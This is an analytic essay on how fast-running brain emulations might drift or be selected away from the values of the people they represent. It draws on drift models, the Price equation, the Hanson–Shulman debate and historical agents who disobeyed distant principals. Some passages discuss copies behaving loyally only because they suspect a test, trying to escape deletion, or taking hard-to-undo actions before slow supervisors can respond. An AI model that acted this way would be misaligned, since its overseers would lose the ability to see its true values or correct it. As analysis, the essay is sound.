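The variance grows in proportion to subjective time, *T*. Since *T* = *k* × *t*, where *t* is calendar time, the standard deviation is σ√(*kt*). If a typical step is one point, the typical gap after one calendar year is one point at *k* = 1 but only about 32 points at *k* = 1,000, because many of the random steps cancel out.

Now add contact. Suppose it closes a share *c* of the gap in each calendar year, however fast the group is running. That year contains *k* subjective years, so each of them closes only *c*/*k*, and

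next year's gap = (1 − *c*/*k*) × this year's gap + a random step.

In the long run the variance, *V*, stops changing from year to year, which means that

*V* = (1 − *c*/*k*)² × *V* + σ².

Expanding the square gives 1 − 2*c*/*k* plus a term small enough to ignore. The equation then becomes 2*cV*/*k* ≈ σ², so

*V* ≈ *k*σ²/(2*c*), and the standard deviation is about σ√(*k*/(2*c*)).

With contact fixed in calendar time, the long-run gap therefore grows as the square root of *k*, which is about 32-fold at *k* = 1,000. If contact closes a tenth of the gap each calendar year and a typical step is again one point, the long-run gap is about 2 points at ordinary speed and about 71 points at *k* = 1,000. Contact also takes effect slowly. After the first calendar year at *k* = 1,000, the typical gap is 30 points, compared with 32 without contact.

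The result depends on *k* only because the amount of contact is fixed per calendar year. If contact closed a fixed share of the gap each subjective year, *k* would drop out and a fast group would stay as close to society as a slow one. But that would require *k* times as much contact per calendar year, and time spent at ordinary speed quickly uses up the advantage of being fast.

The square-root result is also optimistic, because it assumes that the steps have no direction. Suppose instead that they push values in one direction by an average of *b* points per subjective year. The gap then settles at *b* × *k*/*c*, where the pull of contact balances the push, so it grows in proportion to *k* rather than to its square root. A push of a hundredth of a point per year would produce a gap of a tenth of a point at ordinary speed, too small for anyone to notice, and 100 points at *k* = 1,000. Employers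 would create such a push if they kept copying the same type of worker, and the Price equation, the standard formula for how selection changes an average, would give its size.

An equally important omission on the other side is anything within the fast minds that would hold their values in place. They would have human temperaments, memories and perhaps a constitution. Suppose these close a further 1% of the gap in every subjective year. The long-run gap then falls from 71 points to about 7 at *k* = 1,000, and is still about 7 at *k* = 1,000,000. Even a very weak anchor can cap drift, provided that it is internal to the fast minds and doesn't weaken over time. Whether they would have such an anchor was already the weakest point in the theoretical case, and in this calculation it appears to matter more than the value of *k*.

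Nobody has measured the drift rate of values, or the strength of the pull, the push or the anchor. Bentley and colleagues say it is extremely difficult, even for most ordinary cultural data, to estimate the product of group size and innovation rate on which their model depends. The random walk therefore shows how a gap would change with *k*, but not how big it would be. If a typical yearly step is a hundredth of a point, the gap may still be small after being multiplied by 32. The formula soon stops being valid if a typical step is three points, because it gives distances larger than the scale allows.

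### When difference itself weakens influence

In the random walk, contact pulls hardest on groups that have moved furthest away. Real influence may work the other way round, because people tend to listen to those who are like them. Axelrod (1997), in *The Dissemination of Culture*, built a model on this idea. Each agent has a fixed place on a grid and a list of cultural features, and each feature can take one of several forms. The computer repeats three steps:

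1. It picks two neighbours at random.
2. It lets them interact with a probability equal to the share of features they have in common.
3. If they interact, one of them copies a feature on which they differ.

In Axelrod's model, neighbours on a grid who share two of five features interact in 40% of their encounters. A successful interaction gives them a third shared feature, which raises the rate to 60%. Neighbours with no features in common never interact. The grid eventually freezes into regions whose members are identical and share no features with neighbouring regions. *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture* proves that every run ends in a frozen state, and that the chance of reaching any particular one depends on the starting state.

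For fast minds, this suggests a point of no return, after which contact with society no longer changes anything. But the model is better at explaining why differences last than how they begin. No new forms appear in it, so two groups that started identical would stay identical. Emulations of ordinary people would start out sharing nearly everything with society, so some other process, such as drift, would have to remove most of that overlap before this mechanism mattered.

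The freezing is also fragile. In *Global culture*, Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues added noise by occasionally changing a single feature at random. Such a change sometimes gives two neighbours from different regions something in common, so they can influence each other again and one region may absorb the other. If random changes are rare, this continues until a single culture covers almost the whole grid, but if they are frequent, new differences appear faster than copying can remove them and diversity survives. The threshold rate is about one random change per *N* ln *N* encounters, or one in roughly 20,000 for 2,500 agents. This rate falls towards zero as the population grows, so very large societies stay diverse with almost any amount of noise.

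Groups that differ enough stop converging in Axelrod's original model, but with a little noise they may keep converging. Klemm and colleagues got much the same results even when agents copied their neighbours regardless of similarity. They also found that over long periods a uniform grid jumps from one shared culture to another. A small community of fast minds could likewise stay united and still end up with values far from those it began with.

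Diversity survives more easily in more recent versions of the model. Campos, Reia and Fontanari (2025), in *Non-equilibrium phase transition and cultural drift in the continuous-trait Axelrod model*, let each trait take any value between 0 and 1 and made copying slightly inaccurate. They conclude that large societies would then very probably stay fragmented, with groups that never fully settle. Flache and Macy (2008), in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, had several neighbours influence an agent together instead of one at a time. One odd neighbour can then no longer reopen a closed border, because the others outweigh it. *Another phase transition in the Axelrod model* (2016) notes that under this kind of group influence, diversity can survive noise that would destroy it under one-to-one influence.

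Flache and Macy conclude, in the 2011 version of their paper, that diversity may last because groups can discourage experimentation, not because people keep inventing new things. Among fast minds, discouraging experimentation could help or hurt their principals, depending on when it began. A community that did so from the start would tend to keep the values it arrived with. If it started only after its values had drifted, it would protect the new values against every newcomer that society sent.

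## Selection among copied minds

If employers chose which emulations to copy, and the workers they preferred shared certain values, those values would spread, whereas random copying favors no value. Selection has always acted on human values too, but slowly. A devoted worker may have no more children than a lazy one, children take about twenty years to grow up, and they often reject their parents' values. By contrast, anyone with spare hardware and permission could copy a successful emulation almost at once, and Hanson expects the copy to start with exactly the same memories and mental habits.

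### The Price equation

George Price, an American who took up evolutionary theory in London, derived an equation around 1970 that separates selection from every other cause of change in a population's average. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it as

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*).

Here *z* is the amount of a trait in one member of the population, and Δ*z̄* is the change in the average from one generation to the next. A member's fitness, *w*, is its successors' share of the next generation divided by its own share of this one, so the average fitness is always 1. The selection term, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if members with more of the trait leave more successors, and negative if they leave fewer. The last term is the average of Δ*z*, the difference between a member and its successors, weighted by fitness. The average trait therefore changes because some members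 leave more successors than others, and because successors differ from the members they came from.

Suppose a firm has ten emulations. Five want two hours of leisure a day and five want six, so the average is four. The firm replaces each of the first five with three copies and each of the others with one. The fitnesses are 1.5 and 0.5, and

Cov(*w*, *z*) = ½(1.5 × 2) + ½(0.5 × 6) − 4 = −1 hour.

After a tiring year, every copy wants half an hour more leisure than its predecessor did, so the second term is +0.5. The average has still fallen from 4 hours to 3.5, so someone who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the workers had become more devoted to their jobs.

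Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, shows how easily people who study culture can be misled about whether selection caused a trend. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each learner picking up songs from five earlier singers. In one simulation, learners preferred singers with simple, predictable songs. In another, they chose singers at random but forgot the surprising passages and replaced them with more obvious ones. In a third, they preferred singers with complicated songs but forgot so much that the songs became simpler anyway. The average song simplified in almost the same way each time, even though selection favoured simplicity in the first simulation, neither simplicity nor complexity in the second, and complexity in the third.

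Nettle argues that changes during transmission matter more in culture than in genetics, because a cell copies its DNA while a learner has to reconstruct a song from what they heard. Duplicating an emulation is closer to copying DNA. Unless engineers alter the copy, it can differ from the original only through its later experiences. Changes during transmission could therefore interfere much less with selection on emulations' values than they do in human culture.

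The equation can produce a forecast only with further assumptions about which emulations people will copy and how long those emulations' preferences will last. Critics have compared it to a footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that it makes no predictions, but defends it as a definition of selection.

### How fast a favoured type could take over

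Take a type of emulation that starts as 1% of the population, perhaps one that doesn't mind working without holidays. Its numbers grow 20% faster per subjective year than everyone else's, and its copies keep the trait. The ratio of this type to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.2 each year. To make up 99% of the population, the type needs a ratio of 99 to 1, which is 9,801 times higher. The number of years is therefore

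ln(9,801) / ln(1.2) ≈ 50.

| Growth advantage per subjective year | Subjective years from 1% to 99% | Calendar time at *k* = 5 | Calendar time at *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 924 | 185 years | 11 months |
| 5% | 188 | 38 years | 10 weeks |
| 20% | 50 | 10 years | 18 days |
| 100% | 13 | 2.7 years | 5 days |

With a 20% advantage, the type takes 13 subjective years to reach a 10% share. At *k* = 1,000, that gives ordinary people about five calendar days to notice it while it is still a small minority. It then grows from 10% to 90% in 24 subjective years, or nine calendar days.

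A large population slows random drift but does not slow selection. A value with a 20% advantage takes about fifty years to spread through a group of any size, once enough minds hold it that chance is unlikely to eliminate it. If people with some value had 20% more children than others in each 25-year generation, and every child kept the value, it would take about 1,260 years to spread as far.

The calendar figures also assume that whoever chooses which minds to copy works at the emulations' speed. If managers running at ordinary human speed made the choice once a calendar month, with a 20% advantage in each round, the change would take about four years at any *k*. Hardware also limits how fast a favoured type can spread. At *k* = 1,000, Hanson's economy takes 83 subjective years to double, so computing capacity would grow by less than 1% a subjective year. A favoured type could grow much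 faster than that only by replacing others. Hanson's scenario has this turnover, because most of its emulations are temporary copies.

### Hanson's prediction for a competitive economy

Hanson argues that selection among emulations would be strong because copying drives down wages. If an emulation earns much more than its hardware costs, someone can profit by making another copy to do similar work, and the extra workers push pay down. He thinks that once firms have scanned about 1,000 people who can compete for jobs, and have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. At those wages, a small difference in productivity can decide which emulations keep running.

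Hanson calls all the copies of one original person a clan, and he expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Their originals would be about one in eight million of the people alive today, and he compares them to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Judging by the traits that go with productivity today, he expects them to be unusually smart, conscientious, agreeable and religious, and often married. They would work perhaps 12 hours of every subjective day. If firms chose a public's representatives for productivity, the representatives would differ from the public even before running faster had changed them.

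Hanson also predicts that poverty would revive farmers' values, including respect for hierarchy, but for a different reason. He argues that strong cultural pressure turned foragers into farmers, and that industrial wealth has since relaxed this pressure, so people in rich countries have moved back towards forager attitudes, with more interest in leisure, travel, variety and consensus. He expects poverty to restore the pressure, though he thinks emulations' attitudes to sex would stay closer to those of foragers. Much of this change would be adaptation, which belongs in the second term of the Price equation. It is also less certain than the effect on working hours, because Hanson says emulations need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness, and low wages may not produce farmers' values without those hardships.

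### Copies willing to end

Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members sacrifice themselves for a shared aim.

Superorganisms would be more productive because their members would consent to being deleted. People work much better at some moments than at others, so a firm could save an emulation at its freshest, start a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. A firm could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best pupil as the template for the next round and delete the rest. Emulations who cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape. When wages barely cover hardware, even a modest productivity advantage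 would let superorganisms outbid these emulations for the hardware they need to run.

Shulman doesn't think such people would be hard to find. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Others might accept deletion even if they think it is death, as some soldiers are willing to die for their country. He acknowledges that the survey asked about a person's successor and not about other copies living at the same time, which is the harder case.

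He gives the example of a war in which striking first would completely destroy the enemy but kill 90% of the attacker's own population. Individuals who valued their own lives would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could treat those deaths as ordinary deletions and use hardware taken from the loser to replace the members it lost.

Hanson disagrees in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observes that values are closely shared within organisms and small teams but not within nations, and takes this as evidence that shared values become harder to maintain at large scale. He adds that relying on short-lived copies of one saved mind would reduce innovation. Copies that adapted to different jobs would learn different things, and there might be no easy way to merge them afterwards. The copy that was best on average might also be much worse at each job than a specialist. He thinks property,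 contracts and trade could supply most of the gains that Shulman describes. For example, an emulation could agree, before anyone copied it, that each copy would end when it could no longer pay to live.

Hanson's reply is convincing against superorganisms that cover the world, but it doesn't answer much of the argument about smaller ones. He grants that workers copied from one heavily trained emulation would find it easier to agree on values, and his alternative still requires people who accept a copy's death under a contract. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he says finding people willing to make low-paid copies would take little selection if many are willing already. Another commenter replies that the easiest recruits would be egoists who don't care about their copies. Copying them would spread a worrying trait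 among people who are supposed to act on behalf of others.

### What competition could remove

As Shulman summarizes it, Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* raised the broader worry that unrestrained competition among emulations could largely remove happiness, conscious experience and humour from the future. Suppose two emulations are equally productive per hour, but one works 12 hours a day while the other works 11 and spends an hour singing. The first produces 9% more, so competition could eliminate singing even if neither disliked it. If the number of copies of each grew in proportion to its output, copies of the first could go from 1% of the population to 99% in about 107 subjective years, or 39 calendar days at *k* = 1,000.

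In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers minds that hand over more and more of their thinking to outside programs until little of the individual is left. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) includes this among several things that would have to remain technically impossible for human nature to survive competition intact. In the extreme case, an advanced civilization might continue with nobody in it to enjoy it.

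How soon an unconscious economy could emerge depends on how easily engineers can remove parts of a mind. Hanson thinks brains are too complicated for emulations to lose major human capacities, but he expects their inclinations towards things like art, sex and parenting to weaken. He also thinks happy people are more productive. Both points make an unconscious economy less likely among close copies of human beings. They are less reassuring about singing, because employers could discourage it without redesigning anyone.

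### Breeding for intelligence

People might also use selection deliberately to make emulations more intelligent. They would make many copies, alter each one's brain slightly, test them, keep the best and repeat. Because nobody understands the brain well, most alterations would do damage, and some that raised intelligence would also change what the emulation cared about. For example, an alteration that improved concentration by weakening affection would pass an intelligence test, and each successful round could add another such change.

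One defence would be to leave long gaps between rounds, so that the improved minds had time to find a safer method. Another would be to stop after a few rounds, when the emulations were only somewhat cleverer than any human, and let them work on the problem directly. Either would require everyone with the technology to agree, since a rival who ran more rounds would pull ahead. Unless someone finds a shortcut, testing a brain's ability will at least take time, because the brain has to attempt hard problems, and other emulations could watch for trouble meanwhile.

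The choice of volunteers might do as much harm as the alterations. Early scans would probably destroy the brain and might well fail, so they would attract people who tolerate risk. Volunteers who bred altered versions of themselves would also have to accept creating many psychologically damaged copies. Both requirements would tend to exclude cautious people, who are the most likely to worry about keeping their values stable. However, many of today's emulation enthusiasts are also concerned about the safety of advanced AI.

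### Whether competition would produce familiar values

Most recent arguments about competing minds concern AI systems, but many also apply to emulations. Optimists point out that human values came out of fierce competition. Groups whose members cooperate tend to beat groups whose members fight each other, and optimists see affection, loyalty and anger at cheaters as ways of sustaining cooperation. They expect competing artificial minds to develop something similar.

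They also doubt that one ruthless type would take over. Plankton compete intensely for sunlight in a fairly uniform ocean yet remain extremely diverse. One reason is that when a species becomes common, others gain more by evolving to counter it, so its advantage shrinks. Labour markets could work the same way. If nearly every worker were obedient, firms might pay extra for one who argued, and obedience would stop spreading well short of 99%.

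Critics agree that competition can reward cooperation, but doubt that it rewards caring about anyone. Corporations keep agreements and guard their reputations, yet a world containing only corporations would have nobody who could benefit. People can't reliably calculate when stealing would benefit them, so they follow a rule against it and come to value the rule. A mind that could make the calculation might cooperate just as well without valuing such a rule.

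Emulations would start with human attachments, which makes the optimists' case stronger for them than for other software. But identical copies could trust one another without many of the habits that strangers need, and ordinary humans would be slow trading partners with little to offer. Emulations might well remain loyal and kind to one another while becoming less and less so toward ordinary humans.

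Hanson has come to see weak selection as the greater danger. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that the world's cultures now vary less than they did a few centuries ago, change their norms faster and face much less pressure from poverty, disease and war. Harmful norms therefore persist instead of dying out with the cultures that hold them. He blames this for falling birth rates, and estimates that shrinking populations will nearly halt innovation after the equivalent of a bit more than 50 years of progress at past rates.

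Digital minds on subsistence wages would face strong selection again, which he thinks might fix the problem. He is less sure that the other causes of drift would weaken. Easy communication would make digital cultures more alike, though different groups might handle the transition differently, and he sees no reason for their norms to drift less than ours do. He also warns that people who tightly controlled digital minds could stop them from forming their own cultures, and so prolong the drift.

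"Maladaptive" in this argument means bad at surviving and spreading, not necessarily bad by the standards of the people concerned. Couples who have one child because they want time for other things may be entirely satisfied with their choice. Selection would correct the drift by replacing such preferences, so Hanson's remedy is itself a form of value divergence, though one he would accept.

### How far the assumptions hold

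The dramatic predictions hold only if copying is cheap. If emulations cost as much as the LessWrong memo estimates, there would be no mass labour market for them, and a project might have only a handful of emulations. The choice of the first few people to emulate would then matter far more than later rounds of copying.

Low wages are not inevitable either. A government could pay its representatives' hardware bills regardless of what they produced, so market competition would not eliminate them. But its officials would still be selecting among the representatives if they copied the ones whose reports they liked best.

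The assumption that values are heritable is the safest, and it means that values can spread just because they accompany useful skills. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, so a useful gene is soon separated from most of the genes it started with, whereas copying a mind keeps its skills and values together. If the best programmer available happens to think animal suffering doesn't matter, that opinion spreads with the programming skill, and the covariance in the Price equation is just as large as if employers had wanted the opinion. With only 1,000 clans, accidents like this could determine which views prevail on many questions unrelated to work.

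Regulation could prevent much of this. One suggestion in *Superintelligence 18* is to treat all copies of a person as a single citizen, with one set of votes and one basic income to divide among them. Making more copies would then bring no extra political power. But the law would have to decide when a copy had changed enough to count as a separate citizen, who could claim a new share. Supporters suggest a yearly quota for such claims, tied to economic growth.

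Hanson thinks global limits on copying would need surveillance that is hard to manage. Shulman adds that if economies doubled within weeks, a country that restricted copying might fall far behind one that didn't, and could abandon its rules or lose a war. He thinks a single world authority could control such competition, perhaps staffed by copies with identical, tested loyalties. It could have one inspector for every other resident, enough to enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship.

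### When selection would hold values steady

Gardner notes that the selection term can also be written as

Cov(*w*, *z*) = *β* × Var(*z*),

where Var(*z*) measures how much members differ in the trait and *β* is the slope of the straight line that best relates fitness to it. Selection leaves the average alone if either is zero. All fresh copies of one saved mind start with the same values, so among them there is nothing to select, and deleting each copy after a short time, as Shulman proposes, would leave it little chance to change. The slope is zero when a value has no connection, even an accidental one, with who gets copied.

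Principals could also use selection to oppose change. Suppose managers make fewer copies of workers whose opinions are further from the public's, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. A worker one within-group standard deviation from the public gets 0.5% fewer successors per subjective year than one who agrees with it exactly. If opinions are distributed symmetrically around the group's average, the Price equation implies that the average closes about 1% of its gap from the public each subjective year. In the random-walk calculation, an internal pull of that strength cut the long-run gap at *k* = 1,000 by about 90%.

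That is a large benefit from a very mild preference, but the managers have to know what each worker values. Shulman suggests long psychological testing, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some time in simulations they can't tell from reality. He thinks those in unusual situations would behave especially loyally because they would suspect a test. That would make them more reliable workers, but it would hide the differences in values that managers needed to see.

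## Historical records of distant agents

The directors of European trading companies in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries also found it hard to tell what their workers really wanted, because the workers were thousands of miles away and letters took months to arrive. The companies kept unusually full records, so economists and sociologists can estimate how often employees ignored instructions and what restrained them.

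In what economists call the principal-agent problem, a principal relies on a representative, or agent, who knows more about the work and doesn't want exactly the same things. Suppose a merchant in the Indian port of Surat reports a poor year. His directors in London can't tell whether the cotton crop failed or he sold the best cloth on his own account. If they lived nearby, they could ask other merchants and dismiss him within a week. From London, they have to wait for news, much of which comes from the merchant himself and from the ship's officers who carry his letters and may be his partners. They also have to leave much to his judgement, because a detailed order will be out of date when it arrives.

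*Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (Erikson and Bearman, 2006) puts the English East India Company's posts in Asia six to eight months from London. Dutch ships took about eight months to reach Batavia, now Jakarta. The voyage to Hudson Bay in northern Canada was much shorter, but ships could usually get in only once a year, when the ice had cleared. A fur trader who wrote home in September normally waited until the next August for an answer. The last column of the table shows how much calendar time a mind at *k* = 1,000 would need to live through the same wait.

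| Company | Letter one way | Shortest usual wait for an answer | Same subjective wait at *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English East India Company | 6 to 8 months | 12 to 16 months | 9 to 12 hours |
| Dutch East India Company | about 8 months | about 16 months | about 12 hours |
| Hudson's Bay Company | 2 to 3 months | about a year | about 9 hours |

A supervisor who answered such a mind's evening question the next morning would keep it waiting, in its own time, about as long as the directors in London kept their merchants waiting. At *k* = 5, the supervisor would have to take two or three months to answer for the wait to be as long.

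### Captains who traded for themselves

Until about 1680, the English company's ships carried goods between Asian ports as well as to and from England. The directors then gave up the trade within Asia and wanted captains to load their cargoes and sail home after about six months in the East. But they also gave officers generous cargo space to trade their own goods between Asian ports, so a captain could make money by staying longer. If he missed the seasonal winds for the voyage home, he had many more months to buy and sell.

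Erikson and Bearman studied 4,572 voyages between 1601 and 1833, using catalogues of ships' logs, journals and company papers. Captains did not record in their logs that they were cheating their employers, so Erikson and Bearman inferred it from the ships' routes. They counted a voyage as private trade if the ship stayed in the East longer than the average for its season and also returned to a port after visiting at least two others. Of 1,070 voyages between 1680 and 1764, 288 (27%) met both conditions.

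This measure was checked against how many of the trading regions relevant to each voyage the captain already knew. A private trader had to deal with unfamiliar officials, customs duties and bribes without the company's help, so experience should have mattered more to him than to a captain following orders.

| Relevant regions the captain already knew | Voyages | Share counted as private trade |
|---|---|---|
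| None | 303 | 26% |
| 1 | 367 | 18% |
| 2 | 254 | 30% |
| 3 | 105 | 38% |
| 4 or more | 41 | 66% |

Apart from newcomers, the share rises steeply with experience. The figure for newcomers is probably too high, because inexperienced captains often missed the season by accident. Captains may have always wanted the money and learned over time how to make it. This is a simpler explanation than a change in values that made them less loyal the longer they worked in Asia.

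The sailor Edward Barlow resented the rules while he was still a first mate. Writing about a voyage in 1682, he complained that the company made its servants put up a large bond and swear not to deal in the goods it reserved for itself, which were the only ones worth trading. As for how well they had kept the oath, he wrote, "let their own consciences be the judge". He later became a captain and a private trader.

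The directors fought this private trade for decades. The fees they paid shipowners when ships came back late may have taken up to 36% of the profits in some seasons. Yet the company gained from the disobedience in the long run. When Erikson and Bearman removed the private voyages from their map of the trade routes for 1712, 1720 and 1728, the network split into two unconnected regions. Removing the same number of other voyages to the same destinations did less damage. Private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to find new ports that later became part of the network. An employer can therefore benefit from selfish disobedience, so good results don't show that a representative shared the employer's aims.

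### What kept employees in line

The company also employed resident merchants in Asia, and private trade seems to have made them easier to control. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, concludes that private trade and the threat of dismissal made their contracts work, while salaries and bonds did little.

Suppose, for example, that a merchant earns a salary of £20 a year and could steal £1,000 from the company. The company's London office would find out and dismiss him two years later, when he might otherwise have worked another ten years. If he would lose only his salary, dismissal costs him £200 and he gains by stealing. If he also makes £500 a year by trading with the help of the company's resources, dismissal costs him £5,200, so he is better off staying honest even though the punishment is slow.

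Casas-Arce and Hejeebu add in *Job Design and the Benefits of Private Trade* that this kind of freedom can help an employer avoid hiring low-ability people. The captains' story conflicts with the merchants' less than it seems to, because a merchant could trade privately and still do the company's work, whereas a captain who spent an extra year sailing between Asian ports was using a ship that the company needed in London. Both arrangements gave employees a reason to behave well, whether or not they cared about the company, for as long as they wanted money and expected to keep their jobs.

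The Hudson's Bay Company tried to prevent private trade altogether. *Covenant Servants* (Stephen, 2009) reproduces the oath that all employees swore at York Fort on Christmas Eve 1718. They promised not to trade with the local people except on orders, to report anyone who did, and to give up their wages if caught. The company's surviving contracts from 1776 have similar terms. One is with John Agnew, a surgeon of about 19, who was to earn £40 a year for three years. If he broke the contract, he would lose all the pay he was owed and forfeit £80, or two years' salary, on top of any damages.

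Employees didn't always accept such terms willingly. Broyles's *The Master's Measure* describes how, in the 1680s, a captain named William Bond refused to take an oath against private trade and gave in only when the company threatened to discharge him immediately.

In *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* (1990), Carlos and Nicholas dispute a view historians had often argued for, that companies like the Hudson's Bay Company couldn't control their managers because communication was so slow. They argue that the company understood the problem and reduced it through employment contracts, control systems and a social structure at its posts that suited its aims. For instance, the company set standard exchange rates between furs and goods, and its posts recorded what they gained by bargaining for better rates, which gave London some figures to check. In *Managing the Manager* (1993), Carlos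 and Nicholas fitted a mathematical model to the company's experience and concluded that it did control its managers. That conclusion depends on the model, since nobody can count the furs that traders successfully hid.

If they are right, the two companies had very different amounts of trouble, even though employees of both waited a year or so for an answer. One likely reason is that an English captain in Asia could sell almost anything at its many busy ports, while a man with a private stock of beaver skins on Hudson Bay had few ways to get them to a buyer except on the company's ship.

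The Dutch company's experience also suggests that outlets for private profit mattered as much as delay. The company allowed its servants less private trade than the English company did and tried to control them from a single headquarters in Batavia. Erikson and Bearman, drawing on a 1996 study by the sociologist Julia Adams, report that Batavia's officials diverted profits, lived off existing sources of income and failed to open a direct trade with China. Adams also found that Dutch controls broke down as the English company gave Dutch employees more ways to send money home. Letters between Amsterdam and Batavia were no slower than before, but a servant with an illicit fortune could now get it back to Europe without his employers' help.

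Local supervisors and friendships can restrain people even when head office can't. In *Agents with Principles*, Wezel and Ruef (2017) used the records of more than half a million seafarers to study when monitoring and social bonds reduced desertion from the Dutch East India Company. But desertion is another measure of conduct, and a sailor might run away because he had come to prefer life in Asia or because the food on his ship was bad.

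### Territory taken without orders

Governments had the same trouble with soldiers and colonial officials, who could commit a country to ruling a new province before its ministers had heard of the plan. Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion* covers 258 cases between 1816 and 2014 in which a great power took foreign territory by conquest or political pressure and meant to keep it. In 55 (22%) of the 251 cases where it could be established whether leaders in the capital had authorized the move, they had not, and people on the spot had planned it and carried it out themselves. These 55 cases include the French annexation of Tahiti in 1842 and the Japanese conquest of Manchuria in 1932.

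The telegraph greatly reduced unauthorized acquisitions. They made up 38% of acquisitions where the territory had no telegraph station at the time, compared with 8% where it had one. Part of that gap could have other causes, since telegraph lines spread late in the nineteenth century and generally reached nearby places first. Anderson therefore used a regression to adjust for other differences between cases, such as the date, the distance from the capital and the country's form of government. This reduced the gap from 30 percentage points to 23.

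Distance had no detectable effect of its own in that calculation. This is probably the most relevant result for fast minds, which might be in the same building as their principals and still wait subjective months for an answer. A telegraph office might have delivered an answer within a day. For a mind at *k* = 1,000 to get one within a subjective day, its supervisor would have to reply within 86 seconds.

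The result is still a correlation. A place with a telegraph station probably also had more officials, merchants and newspapers, and any of these could have made it harder for an ambitious officer to act alone. Quick communication also didn't always prevent unauthorized acquisitions, since ten of them were in places with a telegraph connection.

Anderson counted only acquisitions that succeeded, because failed attempts left few traces, so the 22% figure also doesn't measure how often officials disobeyed. If a captain raised the flag on an island and his government quietly told him to take it down, the episode isn't in the data. Some leaders also had reasons to hide that they had lost control, which would make the true number of unauthorized successes higher.

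Leaders often kept territory that they would have refused their agents permission to take. Once troops had occupied a province, withdrawing could look weak and anger supporters at home. Leaders were more careful when an acquisition might lead to a clash with another strong state, and only 9% of those acquisitions were unauthorized, compared with 32% of the others. A group of fast minds could put its principals in the same position by finishing something in an afternoon that would be hard to undo.

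Even so, these officers are poor examples of people whose values had drifted from their society's. Plenty of people in Paris, London and Tokyo wanted a larger empire, and an officer who seized territory could expect promotion and applause. He might have held the same views before he left home.

### Orders that Spanish officials suspended

Spain gave its colonial officials a recognized way to disobey. An official in the Americas who thought a royal order was unjust or based on wrong information could declare *obedezco pero no cumplo*, "I obey but do not comply". He acknowledged the king's authority, suspended the order and wrote to Spain with his reasons. The practice came from medieval Castilian law, and its rationale was that the king would not have wanted the order if he had known the facts.

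The best-known test came with the New Laws of 1542, which restricted the *encomienda*, a system in which colonists held rights to the labour and tribute of Indigenous people. One law would have stopped colonists from passing these rights to their heirs. In Mexico, the official the king sent to enforce the laws suspended the most controversial ones after colonists fiercely opposed him. In Peru, the viceroy insisted on enforcing them. The colonists rebelled, and their army killed him in 1546. By then, the king had withdrawn the law on inheritance.

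The officials in Mexico evidently understood something about the colonies that the king's advisers in Spain did not. But their decision also suited the colonists, many of whom lived off the *encomienda*, and harmed the people the laws were meant to protect. Either better knowledge or self-interest could have led the officials to suspend the laws, so the decision by itself doesn't show which mattered more. The formula at least required officials to say openly that they were disobeying and why, which private traders never did.

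The crown also held a judicial review, the *residencia*, at the end of an official's term. A judge invited complaints from anyone, and the official usually couldn't leave or take another post until the hearings were over. Penalties included fines, prison and a ban from office. The judge was often the official's successor, who might be an enemy or might be lenient in the hope of similar treatment at his own review, and some officials escaped punishment through bribery. Britain had no review as regular as this. Parliament impeached Warren Hastings, the former governor-general of Bengal, but his trial opened three years after he had left India, and he was acquitted seven years after that.

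Reviews of this kind can recover money and discourage theft, but they happen after the official has acted. At *k* = 1,000, a four-year term would last 35 hours, so the next few officials would finish their terms while a judge working at ordinary speed was still reading the complaints against the first.

### Self-interest, local knowledge and changed values

Distant agents disobeyed for several reasons, and only one of them was a change in values. Some had been selfish from the start and now had an opportunity to act on it. Others wanted what their principals wanted but knew more about local conditions. A few seem to have come to care about different things because of where they lived and whom they lived with.

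These motives can look alike in the records, but agents with different motives should respond differently when circumstances change. A selfish agent will obey once disobedience stops benefiting him. If an agent disobeys only because he knows more, the quarrel should end when his principals learn the same facts. An agent whose values have changed may keep disobeying even when his principals know those facts and disobedience harms him.

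Most of the evidence from the trading companies fits self-interest. The English captains' private trade declined after about 1764, when the company gained a firmer hold on its routes and growing competition made private voyages less profitable. This happened without a sudden improvement in sailing times, and without anyone having to win back the captains' loyalty. The merchants Hejeebu studied behaved because they had a lot to lose. On Hudson Bay, in Stephen's account, employees adopted the deference that masters expected but kept their own interests, and used deferential language to get better terms.

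Local knowledge explains some disobedience, but agents could also be ignorant. In another article on the Hudson's Bay Company, Stephen cites a report that its traders didn't know what their employers paid for the goods they sent out, and men in the field couldn't calculate profit or loss from the accounts. Such a trader could damage the business while trying hard to serve it. Fast minds could avoid some of this by carrying a full archive, but it wouldn't include decisions their principals hadn't made yet.

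The evidence for changed values comes mainly from individual lives. James Achilles Kirkpatrick represented the East India Company at the court of Hyderabad from the late 1790s until 1805. He wore local dress, married a young Muslim noblewoman and apparently converted to Islam to do so. He nearly lost his post over the marriage. In private letters he came to condemn the way the governor-general treated Indian rulers. Self-interest is a poor explanation for this change, since he risked his career for his new attachments. Better information doesn't explain it well either, because the governor-general knew what he was doing to those rulers and approved of it. But Kirkpatrick had also negotiated treaties that greatly increased the company's power over Hyderabad, so he had gained new loyalties more than he had abandoned old ones.

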